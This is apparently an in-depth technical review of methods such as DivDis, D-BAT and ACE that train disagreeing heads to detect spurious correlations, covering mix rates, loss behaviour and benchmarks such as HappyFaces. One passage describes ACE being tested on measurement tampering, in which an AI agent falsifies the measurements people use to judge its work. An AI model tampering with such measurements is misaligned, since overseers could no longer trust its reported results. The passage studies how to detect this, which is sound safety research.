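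For a mix rate of 0.75, the researchers joined 0s with trucks and 1s with cars in three quarters of the pool, and kept the source data's pairing of 0s with cars and 1s with trucks in the rest. The test set always had a mix rate of 0.5, so a classifier that uses only the digit scores 50% on it and a perfect vehicle classifier scores 100%. They trained LeNet, a small image network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and recorded the test accuracy of the best head, as if an oracle had chosen it.

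D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both DivDis and its sequential version, DivDis-Seq, did best at 0.5. The pattern was the same on the clothing images. At other mix rates, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. A loss that large would take a method that peaks at 80% down to 50%, which is no better than a digit classifier.

Some of the loss is unavoidable. As the mix rate approaches zero, the pool comes to look like the source data and nothing in it distinguishes digit from vehicle, so every method drops toward 50%. Mix rates from 0.5 to 1 are more informative because separating examples make up at least half the pool, so neither method is short of them. As the share of these examples rises, D-BAT improves and DivDis gets worse, as expected from their losses.

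The researchers deliberately gave disagreement a large weight, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for the two versions of DivDis, to see what happens when training satisfies the disagreement term fully. The earlier formula for D-BAT indicates how much this matters. It requires $\alpha(1-r)$ to stay below 1, which for $\alpha = 5$ means a mix rate above 0.8. At a mix rate of 0.5, the second model would give the correct label of a matched image a probability of only

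$$u = \frac{1}{1 + 5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.29.$$

It would therefore mislabel the matched images and score 50%, getting only the mismatched half of the test set right. The formula relies on matched pool images looking just like source images, which they do here because the researchers made both in the same way.

#### Tuning the weight and adding heads

Reducing the weight may not be enough to fix this. Benoit and colleagues tried a range of weights and picked the best one for each mix rate, using a balanced, labeled validation set, but D-BAT still did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Someone with only an unlabeled pool could not tune the weight this way.

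For D-BAT, the likely reason is that the weight must be large enough to move the second model from the digit to the vehicle, but small enough not to force contradictions on matched images. With these images and a mix rate of 0.5, there may be no weight that does both well. The reason for DivDis-Seq is simpler and can be seen in the square. At a mix rate of 1, the diagonal line already minimizes both terms of the loss, so changing the weight between them doesn't change the solution.

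Adding heads did not help either. This is unsurprising for D-BAT, since a third model gains little once the first two contradict each other throughout the pool. A related experiment on Waterbirds-CC supports this. The best D-BAT model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with two, three, four and five models. D-BAT doesn't change its earlier models when it adds another, so none of the three later models can have beaten the better of the first two. DivDis scored between 48.4% and 51.7% with no clear trend, and did worse with 64 heads. The experiment tested whether more heads could make up for a less suitable network, so it is only indirect evidence about a mismatched pool.

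### A much smaller loss on photographs of faces

Benoit and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA-CC, with hair color as the intended concept and gender as the rival. These are the average test accuracies, in percent.

| Mix rate of the pool | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

Both methods lost accuracy in the direction the theory predicts, but far less than on the composite images. D-BAT lost 1.8 points when the mix rate went from 1 to 0.5, and DivDis-Seq lost 1.3 when it went from 0.5 to 1. Both differences are probably real, since they exceed the reported spread of each score, which is 0.1 to 0.3 points at these two mix rates. Choosing the method to suit the pool raised accuracy by 3.3 points at a mix rate of 0.5 but made no difference at 1, where the two methods did equally well even though D-BAT's loss is proper there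 and the DivDis loss is not.

With just three mix rates, we also know only roughly where accuracy peaks. In the CelebA-CC pools of Daniels and colleagues, hair color and gender are independent at a mix rate of about 0.75, so DivDis-Seq may be more accurate there than at any rate in the table.

The losses were small partly because accuracy had less room to fall. With no separating examples in the pool, the best heads still scored 73% to 75%, compared with about 50% on the composite images. A classifier that used only gender would be wrong on every test picture where gender and hair color indicate different labels. So either the test set has few such pictures, or the heads learn a good deal about hair color from the training faces alone. But the methods also kept most of their gains when the mix was different. D-BAT gained 10.0 points between mix rates of 0 and 1, and it kept 82% of that gain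 at 0.5. DivDis-Seq gained 12.9 points between 0 and 0.5 and kept 90% of that gain at 1. On the composite images, the worst mismatches were far more damaging.

Class imbalance could account for some of the remainder. If the pools had roughly the proportions that Daniels and colleagues used, the true pair of concepts would have far less mutual information at a mix rate of 1 than on the balanced composite images. Moving away from the true concept would then reduce DivDis-Seq's penalty by less, though on the square even a small penalty tilted the boundary.

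The size of the loss may also depend on how accuracy is measured. Because blond men are rare in the test pictures, a head could mislabel every one of them and barely lower its average accuracy. On Waterbirds-CC, the ordinary network that Lee and colleagues trained averaged 60.5% but scored 7.0% on its worst group. The loss on CelebA-CC could therefore be larger for the people a hair-color classifier is most likely to mislabel.

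The network itself is another possible explanation. In a comparison on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, which contains images of household and office items in several styles, Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. That is many times the effect of varying the mix between 0.5 and 1 on CelebA-CC. The six scores in the table aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that the 30-point figure is a poor guide to how much accuracy a mismatch will lose on realistic images.

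### Six datasets at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested DivDis and D-BAT at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds for each setting. All six tasks have a complete spurious correlation in the source data. They chose the weight of the disagreement term separately for each task.

| Dataset | Intended concept | Rival concept | DivDis weight | D-BAT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
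| Toy Grid | One coordinate of a point | The other coordinate | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Type of clothing | Digit | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Type of vehicle | Digit | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird | Background | 6.0 | 0.15 |
| CelebA-CC | Hair color | Gender | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Multi-NLI-CC-Binary | Contradiction between sentences | Negation word | 64.0 | 0.1 |

The ratio between the two kinds of separating example was the same at every mix rate, and in Waterbirds-CC it was four to one. The image tasks used ResNet50, a much larger network than LeNet, and the text task used the language model BERT. Every method had two heads.

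Benoit and colleagues recorded only the best head's accuracy on the intended concept, whereas Daniels and colleagues matched one head to each concept, measured the combined accuracy on both, and subtracted the result of ordinary training. The possible gain depends on the test set. Two copies of a perfect background classifier are always right about the background and are wrong about the bird only on separating examples. If those examples make up half the test set, the average over the two concepts is already 75%, so any method can add at most 25 points.

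With results combined over the six tasks, DivDis gained most at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both did worse the further the mix rate moved from these values. These results, from a second team, confirm the earlier one with larger networks, a text task and a stricter measure. The DivDis result also agrees with the formula for $r^*$, the mix rate at which the concepts are independent. That rate is 0.5 for five of the tasks and 0.75 for CelebA-CC, so the combined result should peak at 0.5.

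DivDis had a weakness even where the mix suited it. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, it scored higher on the intended concept than on the rival. This is odd because the labels support both concepts equally and ordinary training favors the rival. Daniels and colleagues attribute its poor combined accuracy on realistic data to heads that blend the two concepts.

An ideal mix also did not guarantee success in the original DivDis experiments. Lee and colleagues made collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the source data. In their unlabeled pool the four were unrelated, which is the mix that suits a mutual information loss. With four heads, DivDis reached 99.4% on the digit from MNIST but only 53.4% on the vehicle from CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing. The tiny images explain only part of this, since a classifier trained directly on the vehicle labels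 reached 68.7%.

#### Why D-BAT did poorly at every mix rate

D-BAT's median gain was low across the whole range of mix rates, including at 1, where its loss is proper. Daniels and colleagues think this is probably because in some tasks neither concept is much simpler than the other. D-BAT relies on simplicity bias to make its first model learn only one concept, and if the two are equally simple, that model tends to learn a blend.

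In Toy Grid, the points form four tight clusters, one in the middle of each quadrant of a square. The labeled clusters are at the top left and bottom right, and the separating clusters are at the top right and bottom left. The boundary that stays farthest from the labeled points is the diagonal between them, which cuts through both separating clusters. So the first model gets half of each separating cluster right, whichever coordinate is the intended concept. If the second model contradicts the first on every one of these points, it gets the other half right, which is no better than before. D-BAT's disagreement loss is then zero, even though neither model has learned either coordinate.

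A further experiment supports this explanation. On the ordinary Waterbirds data, which includes a few mismatched training pictures, D-BAT averaged 60.2% on the bird concept, well below the 84.7% of ordinary training, and its results varied widely between runs. Daniels and colleagues then gave one of the two models background labels to learn from, which made it a cleaner background classifier. D-BAT's bird accuracy rose to 89.6%. DivDis rose only from 91.0% to 91.7%, as expected of a method that doesn't depend on a clean first model. The experiment is more useful for explaining D-BAT's low accuracy than for fixing it, since anyone who can supply background labels already knows what the rival concept is.

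The way the researchers ran D-BAT may explain some of its poor results. Because D-BAT needs two complete networks, they trained each with half the usual batch size and half the usual number of epochs. They also chose its weights without labels from the pool, using a selection rule that they acknowledge is harder to justify for D-BAT than for ACE. On Waterbirds-CC, the rule produced a weight of 0.15, which is 1,500 times the 0.0001 that Pagliardini and colleagues, who had labeled validation data, chose for Waterbirds. The low median is therefore better evidence of how D-BAT performs when tuned without labels than of the best it can do.

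The two studies also used very different weights. Benoit and colleagues set $\alpha = 5$, which was large enough to make D-BAT mislabel matched images at most mix rates. In the later study no weight exceeded 0.3, so $\alpha(1-r)$ stayed below 0.3 and, by the formula, D-BAT should not have mislabeled any. Yet D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 in both studies. A plausible reason when the weight is small is that only mismatched examples move the second model toward the other concept, so the effect is proportional to $\alpha r$. At a weight of 0.3 and a mix rate of 0.1 that product is 0.03, perhaps too little to overcome simplicity bias. Accuracy can therefore fall with the mix rate either because the disagreement term is too strong on matched examples or because it is too weak on mismatched ones.

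#### Losing the signal for tuning

A mismatched pool can also make the settings harder to choose. Lee and colleagues argue that held-out source labels are enough to tune DivDis, because on Waterbirds and CelebA the settings with high source accuracy also had high worst-group accuracy on the target data. They used the ordinary versions of these datasets, whose source data includes some examples where the spurious feature and the label disagree. Under complete spurious correlation, a head that uses only the background gets perfect source accuracy. Daniels and colleagues found that the source loss of DivDis had roughly no correlation with its test error in this case.

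They then added the loss on held-out pool examples. The total predicted test error well for DivDis and D-BAT when the mix rate matched the method's assumption, and less well otherwise. So a user with a pool that doesn't match will also find it harder to tell from the validation loss which training run went well.

### What the oracle choice of heads hides

In both studies, the experimenters used test labels to choose which head to count, which affects what we can conclude from the accuracy figures about detecting ambiguity.

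Scoring only the best head limits the measured loss of accuracy. If D-BAT's second model becomes an inverted digit classifier, the oracle can choose the first model and score 50%. It would score the same if the second model had copied the first. These failures differ for someone looking for ambiguity, because two identical models would suggest that the labels fit only one concept, while the inverted pair would disagree on every image in the pool, including those where the digit and vehicle indicate the same label.

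A head can also score fairly well without matching any concept. The diagonal line that DivDis-Seq learns on the square at a mix rate of 1 is 25 points more accurate than the first head, which counts as a gain under the oracle. But someone inspecting the points where the heads differ would struggle to say what rule separates them.

Choosing the better head with real labels instead of the oracle takes more labels as the heads become less distinct. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the number needed when the labeled examples are chosen at random. Under this bound, picking the better of two heads with 95% confidence takes about 35 labels if their error rates differ by 0.5, as they do on the square at a mix rate of 0.5. At a mix rate of 1, the difference falls to 0.25 and the number rises to about 140. Labeling the examples with the most disagreement should take fewer labels in both cases, but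 the accuracy curves don't account for the labels needed either way.

The two-concept score of Daniels and colleagues is more demanding, because a method cannot do well on it by learning the intended concept twice. It still requires someone to list both concepts and label test data for each, which a person searching for an unknown rival cannot do. DivDis's results on the ordinary Waterbirds data, with bird labels for both heads, show how much the choice of score matters. DivDis was right about the bird in 91.0% of test pictures and about the background in 72.9%. A best-head score would include only the first number and leave out how poorly the other head had captured the rival concept.

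## What happens when separating examples are rare or absent?

The published sweeps rarely go below a mix rate of 0.1, but the rate could be far lower in real use. A method can then fail because the pool or the training batch contains no separating examples, because it contains only one of the two kinds, or because the loss rewards more disagreement than the concepts can produce. Collecting more unlabeled data makes up for a shortage of examples, but it doesn't correct a loss that rewards too much disagreement.

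### Pools and batches with no separating examples

If a pool is a random sample of $n$ examples from a setting with mix rate $r$, the probability that it contains no separating example is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}.$$

At a mix rate of 0.1%, a pool of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no separating examples. The rival concepts then agree on the label of every example in the pool, so comparing heads on it cannot tell the concepts apart. With 3,000 examples, the probability falls to 5%.

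Training also divides the pool into batches. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 pool examples for images and text. At a mix rate of 1%, many batches of that size contain no separating examples.

| Mix rate | Pools of 1,000 with no separating example | Batches of 64 with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically none | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.6% |

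A batch without separating examples is less serious than a pool without them, because the missing examples turn up in other batches. D-BAT adds up a separate penalty for each example, so splitting the pool into batches only makes training noisier. The split matters more for DivDis, which estimates mutual information from the batch as a whole. In a batch without separating examples, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier give identical answers and get the same penalty as two copies of one head. The resulting update pushes the heads to disagree on aligned examples, where they should agree. At a mix rate of 1%, just over half of all batches contain no separating examples.

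ACE has a similar problem because it picks a fixed number of examples from each batch and trains the heads to disagree on them. If the user sets this number to a tenth of the batch, rounded up, ACE picks seven examples from a batch of 64. Even when the true mix rate is exactly 10%, about 54% of batches contain fewer than seven separating examples, so ACE also picks aligned ones. Daniels and colleagues treat the pool as a single set in their proof that the ACE loss is proper, so the proof does not account for these shortfalls in individual batches.

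### When one kind is nearly missing

The mix rate combines two kinds of separating example, and one can be much rarer than the other. In CelebA-CC, blond men make up 2% of the separating examples, and the rest are dark-haired women. The next table applies the group shares from Daniels and colleagues to a pool with a mix rate of 0.1.

| Dataset | Rarer kind | Share of separating examples | Share of pool | Batches of 64 with at least one |
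|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Waterbirds on land | 20% | 2% | 73% |
| Multi-NLI-CC-Binary | Negation word without a contradiction | 6% | 0.6% | 32% |
| CelebA-CC | Blond men | 2% | 0.2% | 12% |

A CelebA-CC pool of 1,000 photographs at this mix rate has about 98 dark-haired women and two blond men, and there is a 14% chance that it has no blond men. The dark-haired women are enough to show that the labels are ambiguous between hair color and gender. But if there are no blond men, "blond" and "blond woman" give the same label to every photograph in the pool, as do "woman" and "woman or blond". A person could spot the ambiguity, choose the head that seems to classify by hair color, and still get a classifier that mislabels every blond man.

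DivDis has an additional difficulty when one kind of separating example is absent. Two concepts can be independent only if all four label combinations occur, unless one concept gives the whole pool the same label. If the pool contains no blond men, hair color and gender cannot be independent at any mix rate, so the true pair of concepts never reaches zero mutual information.

ACE can treat the two kinds separately or together. By default, it treats them as equally common. With the overall share set at a tenth, it would look for three blond men in every batch of 64, although a CelebA-CC batch at a mix rate of 0.1 contains 0.13 on average. Joint treatment instead picks the most likely disagreements of either kind. Daniels and colleagues found that separate treatment worked better on the balanced datasets and joint treatment on the imbalanced ones. The user therefore needs some idea of the balance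 between the two kinds, as well as their total.

Sometimes this balance is known in advance. Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on measurement tampering, where an AI agent may falsify the measurements that people use to judge its work. The rival concepts are "the outcome is good" and "the measurements all report a good outcome". In these datasets the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the concepts disagree only when the measurements report a good outcome and the real one is bad. The researchers therefore removed the opposite kind of disagreement from the ACE loss. With a fake-positive rate of about 10%, ACE did better than DivDis, and both beat two simple baselines. Someone looking for an unknown rival concept would not know which kind of disagreement to remove.

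### A loss that rewards too much disagreement

Suppose a pool of 1,000 examples has ten separating examples and each concept splits the pool evenly. The mutual information in DivDis is zero when the heads differ on 500 examples, and the D-BAT penalty is zero only when they differ on all 1,000. Heads that matched the two concepts would differ on just ten. Any further disagreement has to come from aligned examples, where both concepts give the same label.

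Here is how DivDis would score three pairs of heads on this pool.

| Pair of heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one concept | 0.69 |
| The two true concepts | 0.64 |
| One true concept and one head that gives fifty-fifty odds | 0 |

Finding the second concept lowers the penalty by only 0.06 nats, while giving up on the pool lowers it by 0.69. The values in the table would be the same for a pool of a million examples, 10,000 of them separating. That would be plenty of separating examples to learn from, but the wrong pair would still have the lower loss.

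An experiment by Daniels and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect. They ran ACE with two settings, one that sought disagreement on at least a tenth of the pool and one that sought it on at least half. At a true mix rate of 0.1, the lower setting outperformed every other method they tested and the higher setting did poorly. Both runs had the same datasets and batch size, so a lack of separating examples cannot explain the difference. (The weight on the disagreement term also differed on most of the tasks, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

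### What the user sees

These failures look different depending on whether the source loss or the disagreement term influences training more, and on whether the aligned examples in the pool resemble the source data.

| Stronger influence | Aligned pool examples | Fit to source labels | Heads on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source loss | Either | Good | Agree almost everywhere |
| Disagreement term | Look like source data | Poor for at least one head | Differ on aligned examples |
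| Disagreement term | Look different from source data | Good | Differ on aligned examples |

When the source loss dominates, the method misses the ambiguity. The user sees accurate heads that agree, as they would if the labels fitted only one concept. Stopping training too early can have the same effect. On the toy problem of Lee and colleagues, the heads took about a hundred iterations to start diverging, even though half of the unlabeled examples were separating. A pool with fewer separating examples pushes the heads apart less strongly, so they may take longer to diverge.

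When the disagreement term dominates, the heads disagree on examples that don't separate rival concepts. Daniels and colleagues call this "artificial" disagreement. If the labels fit only one concept, this disagreement is a false alarm. If a rare ambiguity exists, the user gets an alarm for the wrong reason and may dismiss it after looking at the examples. Suppose the heads disagree on 500 pictures, of which only ten separate the concepts. Someone who inspects 16 of the 500 at random has a 28% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Ranking the pictures by strength of disagreement helps only if some of the ten come near the top.

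Held-out source labels can expose some of these cases. On the ordinary Waterbirds data, Daniels and colleagues got extremely poor results from D-BAT when they selected training runs by total validation loss, which includes disagreement on the pool. They suspect D-BAT can "overfit" its disagreement loss, and they selected runs by source accuracy instead. In their experiments with complete spurious correlation, D-BAT's source loss was strongly correlated with its test error. This check fails when aligned pool pictures look different from the source pictures, as with the blue tint described earlier.

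### Do the heads agree when only one function fits?

Lee and colleagues claim that DivDis heads won't diverge when only one function fits the labels. As discussed earlier, modern networks almost never meet this condition. But suppose the condition does hold, and the unlabeled pool comes from the same distribution as the source data and contains no separating examples.

With two possible labels, two heads can disagree on an example only if one of them is wrong. So if the pool has the same distribution as the source data and each head has a source error of at most $\varepsilon$, they disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the pool. That can still exceed the disagreement a rare ambiguity would produce. Two heads that are each 98% accurate can differ on 4% of the pool through ordinary mistakes, four times as many examples as an ambiguity with a mix rate of 1% would supply.

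The proof also assumes that both heads keep fitting the source labels, but DivDis doesn't enforce this, because the source loss is only one term in a weighted total. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the mutual information between two heads, counted once, and suppose the classes are balanced. Two perfect, identical heads have zero source loss and mutual information $\ln 2$, for a total of $\lambda \ln 2$. If the second head instead assigns probability 0.5 to each class on every example, its source loss is $\ln 2$ and the mutual information is zero, for a total of $\ln 2$. The second pair has the lower total whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.

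Lee and colleagues used a weight of 10 on most of their tasks and 1,000 on the text task. For two heads, their published code divides the mutual information by four, which makes the effective weight 2.5 instead of 10, still above the threshold. If the first head stays perfect, the total is lowest when the second gives the correct label a probability of

- about 0.65 at a weight of 2.5
- about 0.55 at a weight of 10.

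This second head still picks the right label, so its source accuracy looks fine and the problem shows up only in its source loss. But DivDis ranks pool examples by the distance between the heads' probabilities, and at a weight of 10 that distance would be about 0.45 on every example. Lee and colleagues' statement is therefore reasonable about which functions can fit the labels, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for the heads that minimize the DivDis loss. Training might stop well before this minimum, so experiments on data with a single plausible concept are needed to measure how often the problem occurs.

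### HappyFaces, a benchmark for low mix rates

In 2022 Aligned AI, which later helped to develop ACE, released HappyFaces, a benchmark that directly rewards methods for coping with few separating examples. The company announced it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a smiling or non-smiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labeled images, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and the others "SAD", so the labels fit both an emotion classifier and a text classifier.

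The unlabeled images include all four combinations of face and word, and their mix rate varies. A method has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text, without being told which combination each unlabeled image shows. The validation images contain the four combinations in equal numbers, and Aligned AI withheld a similar test set.

Aligned AI set two scores:

- **Lowest mix rate:** the lowest rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right.
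- **Average performance:** the area under the performance curve for mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that perfect performance scores 1.

The baseline for both scores is 0.75, which two copies of a perfect text classifier would reach. The company notes that mostly random behavior can also reach this score.

The announcement compares DivDis with the company's own then-unpublished method, "extrapolate", and with a variant tuned for low mix rates. The scored mix rates stop well below the 50% that suits DivDis. The announcement gives the state of the art as 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 from 0% to 30%. These results are 70% and 61% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

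Those are good results for a pool in which nine out of ten images are aligned, but if 0.925 is the average of the two classifiers, one of them may not have passed 90%. Scores of 99% on text and 86% on expression would give the same average. The benchmark also scores by mix rate rather than by the number of separating images. A pool of 10,000 images at a mix rate of 10% contains 1,000 separating images, while the company's stated goal is a method that can detect an ambiguity from a single image.

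#### Objections from readers

One reader of *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* argued that the task looked more like clustering than coping with unfamiliar data. An algorithm could sort the unlabeled images into four clusters and use the labeled data to identify the two familiar ones. It could then build one classifier for each way of assigning "happy" and "sad" to the other two. The reader didn't expect this simple version to win, because the clustering step ignores useful information in the labels.

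The objection is strong when the clusters are distinct and reasonably large. Clustering isn't biased toward a particular mix rate, so it avoids the problem with the DivDis and D-BAT losses. But it needs enough images to identify each cluster, and at low mix rates one cluster may be tiny or missing.

Another reader asked what would stop contestants from cropping the images, since the text is below the face. The reply was that contestants would be asked not to, because cropping would use their own knowledge of what the features were. The first reader agreed that this would be cheating on a benchmark, but said that a buyer of a safety product would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI replied that the benchmark was a toy model of automated monitoring, in which software helps engineers notice when features unexpectedly stop occurring together after deployment. The reader accepted this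 description.

The cropping question is also relevant to how well the results generalize. A face and a printed word occupy separate parts of the image, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than hair color and gender. A method that succeeds with 10% separating examples on HappyFaces may therefore not succeed with 10% on ordinary photographs. One reader suggested Waterbirds, filtered to make the correlation complete, as a more natural alternative.

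#### Later results

A reader who wanted to turn HappyFaces into a competition asked whether a single mix rate would be enough, and was advised to run two challenges, one at 50% and one at 10%. The competition that followed, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), used only 50%. Its images were celebrity photographs with the word "old" or "young" superimposed. The word matched the person's age in all 20,000 labeled images and in half of the roughly 70,000 unlabeled ones.

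Even with this favorable mix, DivDis scored only 64% on the unlabeled images after training on a subset of the data. A classifier that used only the text would have scored 50%. On an easier version with hair color instead of age, DivDis scored 97%. The competition had plenty of separating examples, so the low score on age probably reflects how hard age is to recognize, and perhaps the smaller training set. A detector can miss an ambiguity because the second concept is hard to recognize, even when separating examples are common.

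EffiSciences lists the competition's winners without their scores, so there is no public record of how much they improved on DivDis. The rules banned labeling images by hand, but a reader of the announcement asked whether the ban covered choosing the parts of a pretrained network that respond to faces and not to text. This raises the same problem as cropping, because a contestant who knows the two concepts can supply the separation that the method is supposed to find.

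The ACE paper doesn't report results on HappyFaces. Its other tests add evidence at a mix rate of 10%, but not for the rarer ambiguities that a monitoring system would also have to catch.

### What agreement between the heads can show

Suppose the heads fit the source labels well and agree on every example in a pool drawn at random from the setting of interest. The fewer separating examples the method needs to produce disagreement, the more tightly this agreement limits the mix rate. If one is reliably enough, agreement on 1,000 examples gives 95% confidence that the mix rate is below about 0.3%. The table extends this calculation to methods that need more.

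| Separating examples needed | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 10,000 | Pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 100 | 12% | 1.2% | 0.12% |

Each cell gives the highest mix rate compatible with agreement, at 95% confidence. The first row is an ideal that no result here supports. A user could find out which row applies by planting a known ambiguity, such as a printed word that matches the label, in the data at different rates and checking at what rate the heads begin to separate. But a printed word is easy to learn, so the result would be optimistic for a harder concept like age.

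Even a low limit on the rate of separating examples can allow many of them in practice. If 0.1% of images are separating examples, a system that processes a million images a day will process about 1,000 of them daily, but a pool of 1,000 images from the same stream has a 37% chance of containing none.

The table also assumes that the method needs a certain number of separating examples, but the DivDis and D-BAT losses depend on the share of the pool that those examples make up. If a method works only when that share is at least 10%, its models could agree on a pool of 100,000 even if it contained nearly 10,000 separating examples. Enlarging the pool to a million would not change the 10% limit.

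## What happens when the pool contains several shifts at once?

Unlabeled data from a real deployment usually differs from the source data in more than how often the rival concepts give different labels. A bird classifier trained on photographs may also receive sketches (a new style), distant birds in fog (harder cases) or parrots (a new class). A second cue, such as the time of day, may have correlated with the type of bird in the source data but not in the unlabeled data.

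The DivDis and D-BAT losses do not separate these changes, because on the pool they depend only on the heads' predictions. A disagreement about a sketch counts as much as one about a duck in the woods. Lee and colleagues assume that the source data and the pool are different mixtures of the same underlying domains. This still allows a new style, such as sketches, to appear only in the pool, because a domain can have zero weight in the source mixture, as waterbirds on land do in Waterbirds-CC.

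Harder cases increase the disagreement caused by ordinary mistakes. If two heads each mislabel 20% of the foggy pictures and their mistakes are independent, they differ on 32% of those pictures. The loss rewards such mistakes because they make the heads less alike. With a new class, such as parrots, neither label is right, so training on the source data doesn't stop the heads from giving a parrot different labels.

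### An illustration with photographs and sketches

A new style can do more damage, as a small calculation shows. The source data are photographs of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The pool is half photographs and half sketches, and each half has equal numbers of the two birds. At first, every background in the pool matches its bird, so the two concepts agree everywhere and the mix rate is zero.

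Suppose the first head labels every picture correctly, and the second gives the same labels on photographs but the opposite labels on sketches. Each of the four possible pairs of labels then occurs on a quarter of the pool, so the mutual information between the heads is zero. Each head predicts "waterbird" for half the pool, which satisfies the class-balance term, and both fit the source labels perfectly.

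No term in the DivDis loss can be negative, so no other pair of heads can have a lower total. The bird classifier and the background classifier, which give identical answers on this pool, have a mutual information of 0.69. If training reaches the minimum, DivDis therefore returns a rival concept that doesn't exist, namely "waterbird if it is a photograph, landbird if it is a sketch". The user sees two accurate heads that disagree on half the pool, as they would with a real rival at the ideal mix rate.

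The mutual information is exactly zero because the split is even, but the problem also occurs with uneven splits. With 20% sketches, the second head's mutual information would be 0.19, still far below 0.69. D-BAT's penalty falls with every sketch that the second model inverts, whatever the share of sketches in the pool.

Now suppose one tenth of the photographs and one tenth of the sketches have a mismatched background, again with equal numbers of each bird. In a pool of 1,000 pictures, 100 are now separating examples, so there is a real rival to find. The table compares four possible partners for a head that sorts by background, all of which fit the source labels. The last column gives the average D-BAT penalty when both models are 95% confident.

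| Second head | Share of pool on which it differs | Mutual information | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by background, like the first | 0 | 0.69 | 2.35 |
| Sorts by bird (the real rival) | 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.13 |
| Sorts by background, inverted on sketches | 0.5 | 0 | 1.23 |
| Sorts by bird, inverted on sketches | 0.5 | 0 | 1.23 |

Both losses are lower for the inverted heads than for the real rival. The head in the last row has learned about birds from the 50 mismatched photographs, but it mislabels every sketch.

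Collecting a few true labels may make the result worse. In the third row, the heads disagree on all 500 sketches, of which 450 are matched. The background classifier is right about those 450, and the inverted head is right about the other 50. If the user labels 16 of the disputed pictures at random, about 14 will favor the background classifier, even though the intended concept is the bird. The fourth row has the same proportions, with 450 matched sketches and 50 mismatched photographs. In both cases, DivDis would choose the spurious head based on evidence that looks strong.

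A better mix rate would only partly help. If half the photographs and half the sketches were mismatched, the real rival would also have zero mutual information, and DivDis would not favor either kind of head. A similar tie affects ACE. With its lower limit on the mix rate set at 10%, ACE requires 50 pictures in this pool for each direction of disagreement. The real rival supplies exactly 50 and the inverted heads supply more, so all of them reach a loss of zero, even though the ACE loss is proper here because the limit does not exceed the true mix rate.

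#### Would a network learn the inverted head?

The source loss keeps the answers on photographs roughly the same, because changing them would also change the answers on the labeled pictures. It constrains the answers on sketches much less, so the 450 sketches among the 900 matched pictures in the table's pool are the easiest to relabel. For D-BAT, the pool's 500 sketches together also carry ten times the weight of the 50 mismatched photographs.

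However, the inverted rule is more complicated than either real concept because it depends on style and background together. DivDis heads are linear classifiers on shared features, and a linear classifier that receives only whether the image is a sketch and whether it contains water cannot compute the rule. The shared body of the network would have to learn a feature for the combination. This is possible because training also adjusts the body, but a bias toward simple functions makes it less likely. D-BAT's second model is less restricted because it is a complete network.

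### Pools that don't resemble the test data

Some of the original D-BAT experiments give an idea of how often D-BAT relies on this kind of shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues ran it both with a pool from the same distribution as the test data and with a pool from a different one. In the digit-and-vehicle task, for example, the different pool pairs the digits with frogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 images, but never with cars or trucks.

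| Task | The different pool | Ordinary training | D-BAT, pool like the test data | D-BAT, different pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | Other kinds of clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit and vehicle | Frogs, cats and others | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Tumors (Camelyon17) | Another hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

The figures are test accuracies in percent for a single model. D-BAT kept 86% of its gain over ordinary training on clothing, 66% on tumors and 34% on vehicles.

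The first two tasks allow a shortcut much like the one with the inverted sketches. The second model could sort by digit when the other half of the image is a car or a truck, and reverse its answer otherwise. It would fit every source label and contradict the first model on every pool image without learning to tell a car from a truck. On the test data, where digit and vehicle are unrelated, it would score 50%. The 58.0% on vehicles isn't far above that, so the second model may have relied largely on the shortcut there. The 89.0% on clothing means the second model mostly learned the difference between coats and dresses, although the pool contained neither.

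New classes in the pool can help the method find the intended concept. They seem to help when the features that distinguish them also help distinguish the old classes, as the outline of a garment probably does. This is a guess, because the experiment did not examine which features the second model relied on.

These scores also benefit from the labeled validation images that Pagliardini and colleagues used to choose the better of the two models. In the two digit tasks, the digit was unrelated to the label in those images, so a second model that relied on the digit would have scored badly on them.

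Two other tasks are harder to interpret. In the first, each handwritten digit has its own color in the source data and a random color in the test data. D-BAT scored 90.2% with a pool like the test data and 90.1% with a different one, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. To build the different pool, the researchers moved the digits 5 to 9 out of the training and test data, so the second score is for five classes instead of ten. The score for ordinary training rose from 12.3% to 27.1% with the same change.

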